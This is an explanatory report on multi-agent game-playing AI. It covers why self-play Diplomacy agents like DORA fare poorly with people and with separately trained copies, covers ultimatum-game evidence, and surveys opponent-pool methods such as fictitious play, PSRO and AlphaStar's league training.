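Neither run used human games, so a difference between human and machine habits cannot explain the low scores. A difference in strength cannot explain them either, because both runs scored about half of an even share or less as the outsider. Each agent played badly with copies of the other, even though both had learned in exactly the same way.

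Self-play scores could not have revealed this, because seven copies of the same agent always average 14.3%. Researchers call games between separately trained agents *cross-play*. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recommends it as the test for fully cooperative games, because the training objective in those games does not indicate which convention self-play has settled on. Diplomacy is only partly cooperative, but its support orders raise the same problem.

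### Starting from human games

If the starting point decides which conventions self-play finds, starting from human play should help. Bakhtin and colleagues tested this with the human-initialised agent, which they call HumanDNVI-NPU. They trained both networks on human games and then ran the same kind of self-play, without the double-oracle search. "NPU" stands for "no proposal update", because all candidate moves in the training games came from a frozen copy of the network that imitated people. They also trained a second proposal network on the resulting equilibria, but the agent used it only in the test games after training.

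Freezing the proposals limits how far self-play can drift, because the training games contain only moves to which the imitator gives a reasonable probability. The value network can still learn that some human moves are better than others.

The human-initialised agent scored 36.3% among six SearchBots, compared with DORA's 11.0%, while one SearchBot scored 0.5% among six copies of the agent. Self-play can therefore make an agent much stronger among programs with human habits if training keeps it close to those habits. Self-play did not make the agent any better at playing with DORA, however. It scored 3.2% among six DORAs, and one DORA scored 2.2% among six copies of it.

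The team also varied the length of training and tried the method without the freeze. Each score below is for one copy, with a standard error of about 2 to 2.6 points.

| Proposals in training games | Updates | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 50,000 | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| Frozen | 100,000 | 41.4% | 34.3% |
| Frozen | 300,000 | 35.9% | 28.4% |
| Not frozen | 100,000 | 30.6% | 20.5% |
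| Not frozen | 300,000 | 25.3% | 18.6% |

After 100,000 updates, the agent with frozen proposals scored about 14 points higher among SearchBots than the one without. Stopping early also helped, since the frozen version's score among SearchBots fell by about 8 points between 50,000 and 300,000 updates. More self-play made the agent worse at playing with human-like programs, even though its training games contained only moves that people might plausibly make. The value network may have learned to predict which of those moves the agent's copies would choose.

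The second proposal network still improved the agent, although feeding its proposals back into the training games made the agent drift. When the team removed the network and let the agent choose from the imitator's proposals in the tests as well, the agent's score among six SearchBots after 50,000 updates fell from 36.3% to 25.7%.

Early stopping requires some stand-in for people, because an agent's results against its own copies don't show when to stop. Here the stand-in was a set of programs built from human games, which a trainer without any human data would not have. The 36.3% is also probably slightly too high, because the team reported the best of several versions.

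The 2022 paper repeated the comparison with retrained agents, which played in a mixed population of programs instead of among six copies of one opponent. The version with frozen proposals averaged 20%, the version without the freeze 15%, and DORA 13%, each with a standard error of 1 percentage point. The team also measured how often each agent's most probable move matched the human player's move in about 630 games that the imitator had not trained on. DORA and the version without the freeze moved further from human play as training went on.

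### Incompatible equilibria and other explanations

Bakhtin and colleagues take their results as evidence that Diplomacy has many equilibria and that separate training runs settle in incompatible ones. On this view, DORA plays well within its own equilibrium, and outside agents cannot compete there, even if they were trained by the same method. The starting point influences which equilibrium a run reaches, and some equilibria suit human-like players far better than others. The team concluded that self-play from scratch "may be insufficient" for superhuman play in the seven-player game.

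An earlier finding fits this view. Gray and colleagues had SearchBot compute its equilibrium for a single turn several times independently, and found the results compatible, in that the average of two separately computed strategies was about as close to an equilibrium as either one alone. But all of SearchBot's calculations rest on the same model of human play. Regret matching seems to give compatible answers when the underlying expectations are the same, and DORA's two runs seem to have clashed because each had learned different expectations.

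The scores alone are not enough to show that the two runs reached equilibria. None of the four outsiders tested scored more than 3.2% against six copies of the first DORA, as one would expect at an equilibrium, but four is a tiny sample of all possible strategies. The team directly tested how far DORA was from an equilibrium only in the two-player game.

Unfamiliar positions could also produce low scores in both directions. DORA learned only from games among copies of itself, so another agent's moves may lead to positions that its value network evaluates badly. A lone DORA faces six unfamiliar players, while each of those players faces only one, so the outsider would then do worse even if no conventions clashed. Examining the games could help to tell the two explanations apart. If conventions are the problem, many of the outsider's support orders should fail because the other player ordered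 a slightly different move.

Two runs are also too few to show how many sets of conventions exist or how often separate runs would agree. *ConventionPlay* (2026) illustrates this with a small game designed so that some conventions are harder to discover than others. Its self-play agents fell into four groups with different conventions, but most had learned the easy ones and only a few had learned the hardest. Two runs of such a game could easily agree and still miss a convention that other players use. Agreement between the two DORAs would therefore have shown much less than their clash, which shows that there is more than one outcome.

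DORA only partly supports the claim that insights from two-player games can generalise to games with more players. Xu and colleagues cite it for that claim, along with the Diplodocus paper. They prove that the training objective of their language-model agent, DipLLM, leads to an approximate equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and they use the two papers to argue that this result is relevant to Diplomacy. With seven players, DORA's method did produce an agent that dominates when its copies fill the other seats. But two-player theory also implies that separately trained agents are interchangeable, and DORA's agents were not.

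## Expectations learned from AI opponents that fail with people

Games among programs show that an agent's training opponents shape what it expects from others, but they don't show which of those expectations will fail with people. The best direct evidence on that comes from Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 tournament, in which agents with different training opponents played the same kind of game with people. Three expert players then reviewed some of the games. An agent can go wrong, for example, by learning to count on a mistake that people rarely make.

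### How an agent comes to count on a rival's mistake

Suppose an agent has to choose between two orders for an army. The safe order leads to an average final score of 0.20. The other is a gamble on a neighbour's province, which leads to 0.60 if the neighbour leaves the province open and 0.05 if not. If the neighbour leaves it open with probability p, the gamble is worth

0.60p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.55p.

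This is more than 0.20 when p is above 0.15/0.55, or about 27%. The numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to any risky order.

| Neighbours | Leave the province open | Gamble is worth | Safe order is worth | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals in training | 40% | 0.27 | 0.20 | Gamble |
| People | 10% | 0.105 | 0.20 | Safe order |

In training, the gamble earns 0.07 more than the safe order on average, so over many games the agent learns to choose it nearly every time. With people, the gamble earns 0.095 less than the safe order on average. If the agent's networks stay fixed after training, it will keep gambling however often people punish it.

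In self-play, the neighbour is a copy of the agent that is also learning. In a two-player zero-sum game, it would learn to defend the province, because it loses whatever the agent gains from the gamble. With seven players, it may gain more by using the unit that could guard the province to join an attack on someone else, so the copies may keep leaving the province open. A person in the same position might care more about a secure border.

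The mistake is even more likely to last if the agent's training opponents never learn. A frozen program that leaves the province open 40% of the time will still do so after a million losses.

### The 2022 tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues recruited 62 people from Diplomacy mailing lists and a Diplomacy website to play 200 games of no-press Diplomacy, each with six people and one program. Four programs played 50 games each: DORA, which learned from scratch by self-play; BRBot; and two versions of Diplodocus, which the team trained to stay close to human play.

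The players knew that one of the seven was a program but not which one. If they had known, the other six might have joined forces against it as an obvious first target. The organisers paid people by the hour instead of by results to discourage collusion.

Games could end at the start of any year from 1909, with a 20% chance each year through 1912 and a 40% chance each year after that, so 59% of the games that reached 1909 would be over by the start of 1912. The players knew these odds, and the agents had trained with them. The odds matter because an ally is worth less when the game may be about to end. But the contractor who ran the tournament ended too many of the first 80 or so games early, so the agents in those games had learned to expect a somewhat longer game than they got.

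The team rated everyone on an Elo scale that corrects for the strength of the opposition and for the power each player was given. The team estimated that playing France was worth 102 points more than playing England, which means a player's expected score as France is about 1.8 times that of an equally good player as England.

DORA averaged 13% of the score and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games, below 28 of the 39 people in that ranking. BRBot averaged 23%, with a standard error of 4 points, and ranked sixth, behind three people and the two versions of Diplodocus.

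BRBot's lead of 10 percentage points over DORA is twice its standard error of about 5, so the lead is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The lead was 139 Elo points, which implies an expected score about 2.2 times DORA's in the same seat. BRBot's score is about two standard errors above an even share of 14.3%.

### Why BRBot did better

BRBot was trained against an imitation of human players rather than by self-play. In each training game, one player tried to maximise its score and the other six followed a policy that Bakhtin and colleagues had trained to imitate the play in about 46,000 human games. BRBot therefore learned an approximate best response to that policy. Nobody rated its moves, and it did not play against a person during training.

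BRBot's training opponents opened, attacked and supported one another much as people do, so its expectations were closer to the truth than DORA's, which is the most natural explanation for its higher score. But BRBot's networks also started from human games, while DORA's started from random settings, so the tournament doesn't show how much of the gap in scores came from the opponents alone.

An imitation policy is also an imperfect stand-in for people. Bakhtin and colleagues write that people are less likely than the imitator to make very bad moves, and that a best response can overfit to the imitator by exploiting quirks that only the imitator has. BRBot could easily have learned a gamble like the one above.

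An imitator probably makes the extra blunders partly because it is slightly unsure about every unit. Suppose it has a 3% chance of giving any one unit a bad order. With eight units and independent errors, it has a 22% chance of giving at least one bad order in a turn. A careful person who checks all eight orders together would catch many of these errors.

BRBot also played in the team's mixed population of programs, where it averaged 18%, with a standard error of 1 point. Most of those programs used human data but planned a turn ahead instead of just copying human moves. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that an agent like BRBot may do especially well against pure imitators and less well against other players. It scored 23% among people, which suggests that enough of what it learned still worked.

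### What three experts saw in the games

Scores don't explain why an agent did badly, so the team asked three expert Diplomacy players to review some of the games. Each expert received seven games by each agent, one as each power, with labels that hid the agents' identities. No two experts saw the same games.

All three experts thought DORA was weak. Expert 1 criticised its opening as Russia, its defence as Turkey, and its attack, in one game as France, on Italy, its only ally. Expert 2 thought it fought in parts of the map where it had no reason to be and failed to cooperate with its neighbours. Expert 3 saw it attack too many players at once, without accounting for how this would turn them against it. Expert 1 would have loved to play against DORA, expecting a much better chance of winning outright.

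Expert 1 wrote that in one game as Turkey, DORA repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. The same expert wrote that DORA did not seem to account for "vindictiveness over always playing best". A player who has been attacked may strike back even if another move would score more. In DORA's training games, every opponent was a copy of DORA learning to maximise its own score, so DORA had little chance to learn about revenge for its own sake.

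The experts disagreed about BRBot. Expert 1 ranked it second of the four agents, just ahead of one version of Diplodocus, and rated its tactics as at least human level. Expert 2 found it fairly weak and thought it succeeded mostly when neighbours made severe mistakes. Expert 3 called it middling, strong when it had many units and needed no help, but poor at cooperating.

Expert 2's observation is what one would expect from an agent trained against opponents who blunder often, but it doesn't prove that BRBot was waiting for blunders. Strong human players also profit from other people's mistakes, and the tournament included beginners. Expert 1 admitted that BRBot's results were better than its play felt. The experts may disagree partly because each judged BRBot on only seven games, which the others did not see.

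The experts agreed more about BRBot's cooperation. Expert 1 described it as "hyperactively trying to coordinate", with friendly signals to every other power. Because BRBot sent these signals to everyone, they conveyed no useful information, and it still attacked when it saw an opening. Some of its signals were excellent, but others were dangerous. For example, as Turkey it supported a convoy from Greece to Smyrna, one of Turkey's own home centres. Expert 3 also saw BRBot support moves in ways that suggested it would let another player take its centres.

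### Three ways to be wrong about people

An agent like DORA can fail with people because it predicts their next moves badly, because it misjudges the positions that follow, or because its way of coordinating doesn't match theirs. These causes have different remedies, so the evidence for each matters.

DORA may fail with people because it forecasts their moves wrongly. In effect, it predicts that the other players will follow the equilibrium it has computed for the turn. The Turkish game fits this explanation well, since DORA kept leaving itself exposed to an attack that did come. DORA's drift away from human play during training is more direct evidence than the expert reviews, because the experts saw only DORA's orders and had to infer what it expected.

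An agent can predict the next turn perfectly and still choose a bad move if it misjudges the resulting board. Its value network may be unreliable in positions that never came up in training. It can also misjudge a familiar type of position if people would play on from it differently than its training opponents did.

Stalemate lines are an example of the latter. These are defensive formations that can hold off a stronger attacker indefinitely if the defenders give exactly the right orders each turn. Suppose a line needs six correct orders, and an imitator gets each one right 95% of the time. The line has a 74% chance of holding for one turn, but only a 21% chance of holding for five. An agent trained against the imitator would learn that attackers usually break through, while experienced people might hold the line until the game ends. Bakhtin and colleagues name stalemate lines as positions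 whose values can't be estimated well without a model of people that blunders less than the imitator.

One of their experiments suggests that forecasts and values both matter, and that better forecasts during play are not enough by themselves. They changed the search that agents use during play so that its forecasts stayed closer to human moves. This made little or no difference to an agent whose value network was trained directly on human games, but it greatly helped agents whose value networks were trained on games played with the same kind of search.

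The evidence of wrong values in DORA is only indirect. Expert 3 saw it make easily avoidable blunders even when it was working alone, so a failure to coordinate can't explain them. But unfamiliar positions can't explain a bad first move as Russia, because every training game starts from the same board. BRBot's weak defence when it had few units may come from inexperience. If it usually did well against the imitators, it would have had less practice at surviving with so few.

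**Mismatched conventions.** The best evidence for this explanation is still the clash between the two DORAs that Bakhtin and colleagues trained separately for their 2021 paper. Expert reviews of DORA's games with people support it less clearly. Expert 3 found that DORA occasionally entered good support orders but often bad ones, while Expert 1 thought its support signals were pretty good and attributed the problem to DORA misjudging what people would do.

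BRBot's odd signals may have a related cause. When a unit has nothing useful to do, supporting a move that nobody will make is no worse than holding still, so training gives the agent little reason to avoid it. If an imitator almost never lands an army in Smyrna, offering to support that landing looks harmless. A person can read the same order as an invitation, or as a sign that BRBot plays poorly.

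The three problems overlap. An agent that expects the wrong convention also makes a wrong forecast, and its value network may have learned to rely on both. The tournament compared complete agents, so it can't show how much each problem contributed to DORA's low score. A researcher could learn more by replaying the human games and separately measuring how often the agent predicts the next orders correctly, how well it predicts the final scores, and how many of its support orders fail because they don't match the move they were meant to support.

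### Expecting people to play perfectly

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and expect too much of people. In the province example, suppose the training rivals always defend, while people leave the province open 40% of the time. The agent will choose the safe order and earn 0.20, although the gamble would earn 0.27. Diplodocus's fleet openings as Germany, which Zijlstra described, worked because most French players failed to punish them. An agent that expected the best reply from France would have had little reason to try them.

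Assuming perfect play can also be dangerous, as in DORA's game as Turkey. Suppose Russia would score 0.20 by ignoring an attack from Turkey and 0.15 by striking back. If the person playing Russia cared only about the score, they would ignore the attack, so Turkey could safely leave the border lightly defended. An angry person might strike back anyway, and Turkey would lose centres because it had expected Russia to play well.

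To solve this problem, the agent has to predict which mistakes people make and which moves they choose for reasons other than the score. Making it expect more mistakes in general would not work.

### The ultimatum game

The *ultimatum game* shows the same problem with a single offer and reply. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts the division or refuses it, in which case both get nothing. The proposer mainly has to predict which offers the responder will accept, since there is no map to misjudge and no other player to turn to.

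A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, because refusing pays nothing. A proposer who expects this should offer the smallest possible amount. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) points out that there are other equilibria. If the responder accepts only offers of at least a certain amount, the proposer's best response is to offer exactly that amount, so any division can be an equilibrium. The smallest offer remains after ruling out refusals of positive offers, because such refusals can never earn the responder more money in a single game.

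Learning agents can reach the same unequal result. Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, trained a proposer and a responder together to divide $10, and each agent's reward was the money it received. The responder came to accept every split. The proposer then gained a dollar for every dollar it cut from its offer, and it learned to propose unfair splits.

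People do refuse offers. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first experiment with this game, in which pairs divided 4 to 10 German marks. Lecture slides by Falk, *Bargaining experiments*, give the main results. The average offer was 37%, and 7 of the 21 proposers offered an equal split. When the participants played again a week later, experience had moved the proposers towards the theoretical prediction, with an average offer of 32%, but responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

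Later experiments found much the same. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40%, and responders refused 16% of offers. That rate understates how often people would refuse an offer of almost nothing, because most of the offers were much more generous.

Larger sums made refusals less common but changed the offers only a little. The share offered fell by less than 6 percentage points between the smallest and largest sums relative to each country's income per person. About three quarters of the results came from people playing for the first or only time, so most responders had no earlier rounds to learn from.

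A low offer is worthwhile only if people accept it often. If people always accept $4 out of $10, the proposer can keep $6 for certain.

| Offer out of $10 | Proposer keeps if accepted | Acceptance rate needed to average $6 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $9 | 67% |
| $2 | $8 | 75% |
| $3 | $7 | 86% |
| $4 | $6 | 100% |

According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), about half of responders refuse offers below 20%. Offering $1 out of $10 would then earn the proposer about $4.50 on average. Güth and Kocher describe even lower acceptance, falling quickly towards zero below 20%. The low offer is a mistake by either account. They conclude that proposers earn most by offering about 40% or half, and add that participants who reason as the theory prescribes often fail to reach an agreement.

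What the proposer learns depends on how realistic the responder is. Coletta and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to answer offers as "a human called Jerry" and trained a responder to imitate the answers. The responder refused offers below 20%, and the proposer settled on keeping $8 and offering $2. When they told GPT-4 that Jerry cared a lot about fairness, the split moved to about half. Neither responder learned from people's decisions. The $2 offer is half the average share in the meta-analysis, and Coletta and colleagues cite experiments in which people are less likely to accept offers below $3. People could therefore still refuse many offers from a proposer trained with the first responder.

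However, self-play does not always lead to tiny offers. In *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), two learning programs played the game repeatedly, each learning both roles. Fair splits became common when the programs gave weight to both past experience and future rewards. According to the 2026 review, a responder in this setting can gain in the long run by refusing a low offer now, because refusals push the proposer to offer more.

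An agent trained this way might make offers that people accept, but it would have learned to make them because its copies refuse low offers to get better ones later. People also refuse low offers when they play only once. If the agent learned to make fair offers only in long relationships, it could make a tiny offer to a stranger in a single meeting, and the stranger might refuse.

Human behaviour also varies between groups. Falk's slides cite a study of small-scale societies in which the Machiguenga of Peru refused only one of ten low offers, of about 20%, while people in a large camp of the Hadza of Tanzania refused four of five. At those rates, a proposer offering 20% would earn an average of 72% of the money among the Machiguenga and 16% among the Hadza, compared with 50% from an equal split that everyone accepts. The samples are tiny, but they show how an offer learned from one group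 could fail badly with another.

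## Varying the rivals in training

An agent that has learned what to expect from one kind of rival may negotiate badly with another, so one remedy is to train it against several kinds. The set of players that an agent meets in training is its *opponent pool*. A trainer can fill the pool with only the agent's latest copy, keep past copies too, add new agents trained to beat those already there, or run a league in which some agents search for the others' weaknesses. Adding rivals helps most when they require different strategies and the agent can tell them apart.

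### What a mixed pool can teach

The agent in the earlier example chooses between a safe order worth 0.20 and a gamble on a neighbour's province. The gamble is worth 0.05 + 0.55p, where p is the probability that the neighbour leaves the province open. Suppose half the rivals in the pool are careless and leave it open 40% of the time, while the careful half do so 10% of the time.

| Policy | With careless rivals | With careful rivals | Average |
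|---|---|---|---|
| Always gamble | 0.27 | 0.105 | 0.1875 |
| Always play safe | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Identify the rival, then choose | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.235 |

On average the province is open 25% of the time, just below the 27% at which the gamble becomes worthwhile. An agent that can't tell the rivals apart therefore learns to play safe. An agent that considers earlier turns can do better, even if its networks stay fixed after training, because it can learn a rule such as "gamble only if this neighbour has left the province open before".

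The agent averages 0.235 only if it knows for certain which kind of rival it faces. Suppose it has watched the neighbour for only one turn. If the province was open, the neighbour is careless with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80%, so the gamble is worth 0.237. If the province was guarded, the safe order is still better. An agent that gambles in the first case and plays safe in the second averages 0.209. Its gain over always playing safe is only about a quarter of what it would be if it knew the rival's type.

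Suppose the agent meets a third kind of neighbour after training. It guards the province 90% of the time, as careful rivals do, but it invades whenever the agent plays safe. The safe order is worth 0.08 against this neighbour, while the gamble keeps the neighbour busy and is still worth 0.105. The agent that always plays safe gets 0.08, and so does the agent that identifies its rivals, because it mistakes the newcomer for a careful one and plays safe. Neither benefit of the mixed pool carries over, because no rival in the pool responded to the safe order by invading.

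### Playing only the latest copy

The simplest pool of rivals contains only the agent's latest copy. The trainer stores only one network, and the rival is always about as strong as the learner. However, the agent can forget how to handle strategies that its copies no longer use.

Singh (2026) describes an extreme case in *Territory Paint Wars*. Two players move around a grid of 100 tiles, painting the tiles they stand on, and whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. Singh trained two networks that played only each other, which is a close relative of self-play. After 8,000 games, one of them won 73.5% of its games against a player that moved at random, but after 12,000 games it won only 21.6%. This decline did not show in the training results, because the two networks still won about half their games against each other.

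Each network probably kept adjusting to the other's latest habits without getting close to an equilibrium. Singh describes the outcome as an equilibrium between two narrowly specialised policies, but it can't be one, because an equilibrium strategy in this symmetric two-player zero-sum game would at least break even against the random player.

Singh then replaced one network's opponent with the random player in 20% of training games. Across ten new runs, the network won an average of 77.1% of games against the random player, with results from 55.7% to 93.9%. The comparison is weak because the 21.6% comes from a single run and because the test opponent was the same random player used in training. The result shows that practice against a rival preserves the ability to beat that rival, but not that it prepares a network for a new one.

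Training only against copies does not always turn out this badly. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, against itself in noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. They then tested it on harder games it had not trained on. Its results improved by 28.7% in Leduc poker, where it played a strong fixed program, so some of what it learned from its copies worked against a different opponent. It also improved by 22.9% in a larger version of Hanabi, but there it played with copies of itself, so we can't tell from that score whether it would cooperate well with anyone else.

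### Mixing in past copies

In *fictitious play*, the trainer saves a copy of the agent at regular intervals and trains the agent to score as well as possible against rivals drawn at random for each game from all the saved copies. If the saved copies in Rock-Paper-Scissors play Rock, Rock and Paper, in that order, an agent trained only against the latest copy will switch to Scissors, which loses to the two older ones. An agent that meets all three equally often does best with Paper, which beats the two older copies and ties with the latest.

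In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the strategies learned this way approaches an equilibrium. For games with more players, Anthony and colleagues prove the weaker result that an idealised version of the method reaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, the players' moves may be coordinated, and no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy instead. The result doesn't guarantee how well an agent will do against new opponents who coordinate in some other way.

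Old copies are usually weaker, so training against them can slow learning, and many trainers therefore favour the latest copy. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots this way in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*. They drew the latest copy 60% to 80% of the time and otherwise chose evenly among older ones. Four people then each played five games against the finished agent, trying to push it out of a ring, and won two of the 20. This is encouraging for the method, although the sample is tiny and the game involves no bargaining.

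Diplomacy is a harder test of past copies. In 2020, Anthony and colleagues compared three versions of what they called *best response policy iteration*. Each version started from a network that imitated human play and repeated these steps:

1. Sample some moves the agent could make and some moves the other players might make.
2. Use a value network to estimate how good the resulting boards are, and pick the agent's best move on average.
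3. Play games in which every player chooses moves this way.
4. Train the networks to predict the chosen moves and the results of the games, then start again.

The "latest copy" version responded to the newest network. The "averaged" version trained one network to imitate the average of all best responses so far, then responded to that network. The "past copies" version responded to a network chosen at random from all the saved ones, but trained its newest network only on the newest best response.

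The table shows the average score of one copy among six others. An even share is 14.3%. The scores are accurate to about half a percentage point. "New imitator" is the team's improved version of DipNet.

| One copy of | Six DipNets | Six new imitators | Six averaged | Six latest copy | Six past copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 26.4% | 25.9% | 14.4% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| Latest copy | 20.7% | 25.8% | 20.3% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
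| Past copies | 19.4% | 20.8% | 22.4% | 13.8% | 12.7% |

The past-copies version did best against all three groups of agents trained by these methods, and worst against both groups of imitators. According to the paper's text, it did best against every opponent, but the paper's results contradict this. Varying the rivals made the agent stronger among programs like itself but no better at playing with programs that have human habits. That makes sense, because every rival in the pool came from the agent's own training run.

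When two agents were trained separately by the same method, one copy of one agent still scored between 12.7% and 14.4% against six copies of the other. DORA, which started from random settings, scored far lower in this kind of test. The shared human starting point probably kept the separate runs compatible, so their compatibility can't be attributed to training against past copies.

The latest-copy version also did better than theory suggests. Nearly every saved copy beat all the earlier ones, with no sign of the endless cycles seen in Rock-Paper-Scissors. But all three versions remained easy to exploit. The strongest exploiters, agents built to beat one particular opponent, won 48% of the time against six copies of their target, and further training hardly changed that.

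In a seven-player game, a trainer also has to decide whether to draw all six rivals from the same saved copy of the agent. Anthony and colleagues used one copy for all of them, which preserves the way the rivals coordinate. Six people don't share habits so closely, so drawing each rival separately might prepare an agent better for human opponents, but it would also give the agent fewer working alliances to learn from.

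### Adding best responses to the pool

Past copies enter the pool whether or not they add anything new. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more deliberate method called Policy-Space Response Oracles, or PSRO:

1. Start with one policy for each player, which moves at random.
2. Simulate games between every combination of policies and record the average scores in a table.
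3. Use the table to decide how often each policy should appear as a rival.
4. For each player, train a new policy to score as well as possible against that mixture of rivals.
5. Add the new policies to the pool and return to step 2.

Step 3 determines what the agents learn. PSRO amounts to training against the latest copy if the newest policy gets all the weight, and to fictitious play if all policies get equal weight. With two players, the trainer can take the weights from an equilibrium of the table, which gives the double-oracle method that DORA is named after.

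An equilibrium gives no weight to policies that lose too often, so the learner doesn't waste time on them, but it also gets no practice against weak or eccentric play. Lanctot and colleagues warn that with more than two players, the learner can overfit to the particular equilibrium chosen, so they gave every policy in the pool at least a small chance of appearing. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that PSRO's theoretical guarantees don't extend beyond two-player zero-sum games.

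Lanctot and colleagues tested a faster version of PSRO on laser tag, a video game in which two players score points by hitting each other with a beam. They compared it with ordinary training, in which two agents learn only by playing each other. The table shows the two players' combined points, first when the agents had trained together and then when they came from separate training runs.

| Map | Ordinary, together | Ordinary, separate | Pool, together | Pool, separate |
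|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 30.4 | 20.0 | 28.2 | 26.6 |
| Small 3 | 23.1 | 9.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 |
| Small 4 | 20.2 | 5.7 | 18.7 | 15.9 |

On the last map, the pool lowered scores by about 7% for agents that had trained together, but nearly tripled them for agents that had not. In two other games, where the players had little need to coordinate, ordinary agents from separate runs scored almost as well together as agents from the same run, so a pool could add little.

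The pool in this experiment had ten levels, each trained against the levels below it. On the last map, agents from separate runs scored 24.6% less than agents trained together when the pool had three levels, 15.6% less with five and 15.0% less with ten, so the last five levels added almost nothing. The unfamiliar opponents were also trained by the same method, so the experiment can't show how the agents would do with people.

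Filling in the table of scores takes a lot of computation. With ten policies for each of seven players, the table has 10 million combinations, and each needs enough games for a reliable average. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these simulated games as the main use of computing time in the full method. The reinforcement learning used to train new policies may also fail to find a good best response, as *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes. The pool then grows without becoming more challenging.

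### Leagues with exploiters

AlphaStar, a 2019 program for the two-player video game StarCraft 2, learned in a league whose members had different jobs. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe three kinds of agent:

- **Main agents** are the ones the team wants to use at the end. They play past members of the league, and most often those that beat them. If three past members beat a main agent in 10%, 30% and 60% of games, it meets them in those proportions. It also plays some games against current main agents.
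- **Main exploiters** play only the current main agents and look for weaknesses in them.
- **League exploiters** play past members of the whole league and look for weaknesses that many of them share.

The team periodically reset the exploiters so that they would look for new weaknesses instead of refining old strategies. The league had 12 learning agents, and the team saved almost 900 versions of them over 44 days.

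In a smaller experiment on one map, the main agents reached a rating of 1,540 when they trained without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds. On the usual Elo scale, the 284-point gain means winning about 84% of games against the version trained without exploiters. In the same set of experiments, training against only the latest copy produced a high rating, which is why the team kept that copy in the mixture. However, the agent trained this way lost more often to some of its past versions.

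The finished AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. League training doesn't fully explain this result, because every agent started by imitating human games and was penalized for straying from human play. The agent trained only by imitation ranked above 84% of players. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so people could not study it over many games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't measure how well it would resist such study.

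Many teams lack the resources to run a full league. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a version with one main agent and four exploiters, which generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* proposes getting more from each member by giving exploiters particular goals and training agents to model their opponent during the game. In the province example, modelling the opponent raised the agent's score from 0.20 to 0.235.

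Exploiters may be less useful in a game of alliances. A StarCraft player loses nothing by closing a gap in its defences if the fix takes few resources. A Diplomacy agent that keeps meeting exploiters posing as allies could learn to protect itself by trusting nobody, which would make it a poor ally to people. A league for such a game would also need members that reward trust.

### A rival missing from the pool

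A large pool of opponents can still lack the one that matters. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which nine programs played shippers, who need goods moved, and nine played carriers, who move them. Every shipper bargained over a price with every carrier at the same time. A matching procedure then paired shippers with carriers, at most one each, based on the deals they had agreed. Shippers preferred the deals with the lowest prices, and carriers preferred those with the highest.

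One program, called RL, had learned by reinforcement learning to bargain with one counterpart at a time, drawn from a fairly diverse pool of five programs. But no rival on RL's own side competed with it for the same customer during training, and its reward depended only on the price of the deal.

As a carrier, RL won a match in 62% of negotiations when there were nine programs on each side, and in 84% when the team removed two carriers. When the team removed two shippers instead, RL won a match in 16%. It had learned to hold out for a good price, and shippers with many carriers to choose from took cheaper offers.

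RL's earnings fell less sharply, because the few matches it won paid well. With too few shippers, it averaged $41 above the reference price per negotiation, counting failures as zero, compared with $90 in the balanced market. It dropped from second to fifth among the nine carriers.

The team trained another version, RL2, with one or two rivals competing for the same counterpart. RL2 lost reward if it agreed to a deal and the counterpart then went to a rival. As a carrier, RL2 won a match in about 92% of negotiations in all three markets, but it earned only $36 on average when shippers were scarce, no better than RL. As a shipper in the balanced market, it averaged $788 in profit, while the other eight programs averaged $1,039 to $1,125.

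De Avila-Armenta and colleagues blame a mismatch between training and the tournament. One of RL2's inputs described how its other negotiations were going, but RL2 trained on one negotiation at a time, so that input never changed. In the tournament it had up to nine at once, and the team's code held the input at its training value. RL2 therefore could not learn in training that it might have other options, or detect them in the tournament. In one recorded round, RL2, acting as a shipper, opened by offering about 94% of the most it could afford, and its counterpart accepted at once.

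This explanation is plausible, but the team has not yet retrained RL2 to test it. Training with rivals may not explain RL2's steady match rate, because two simple rule-based carriers won matches almost as steadily with no training. The tournament included no people, and the team works for a company that develops freight-negotiation software. Still, the tournament shows that a training pool has to reproduce the situation as well as the opponents. In training, RL had no competitors, and RL2 had competitors but only one customer to bargain with.

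### When another rival is worth adding

A new rival is useful if it changes what the agent should do. In the province example, the agent should gamble against any rival that leaves the province open between 30% and 50% of the time, so ten such rivals teach it no more than one would. Adding a rival that leaves the province open 10% of the time gives the agent a reason to watch its neighbours.

Near-copies can also do harm by making one kind of rival too common in the pool. If six of every ten rivals are careless and four are careful, the province is open 28% of the time. The gamble is then worth 0.204, so an agent that can't tell rivals apart goes back to gambling and accepts its losses to the careful ones. A trainer therefore has to choose the proportions as carefully as the members, since 900 saved versions may include only a few distinct rivals.

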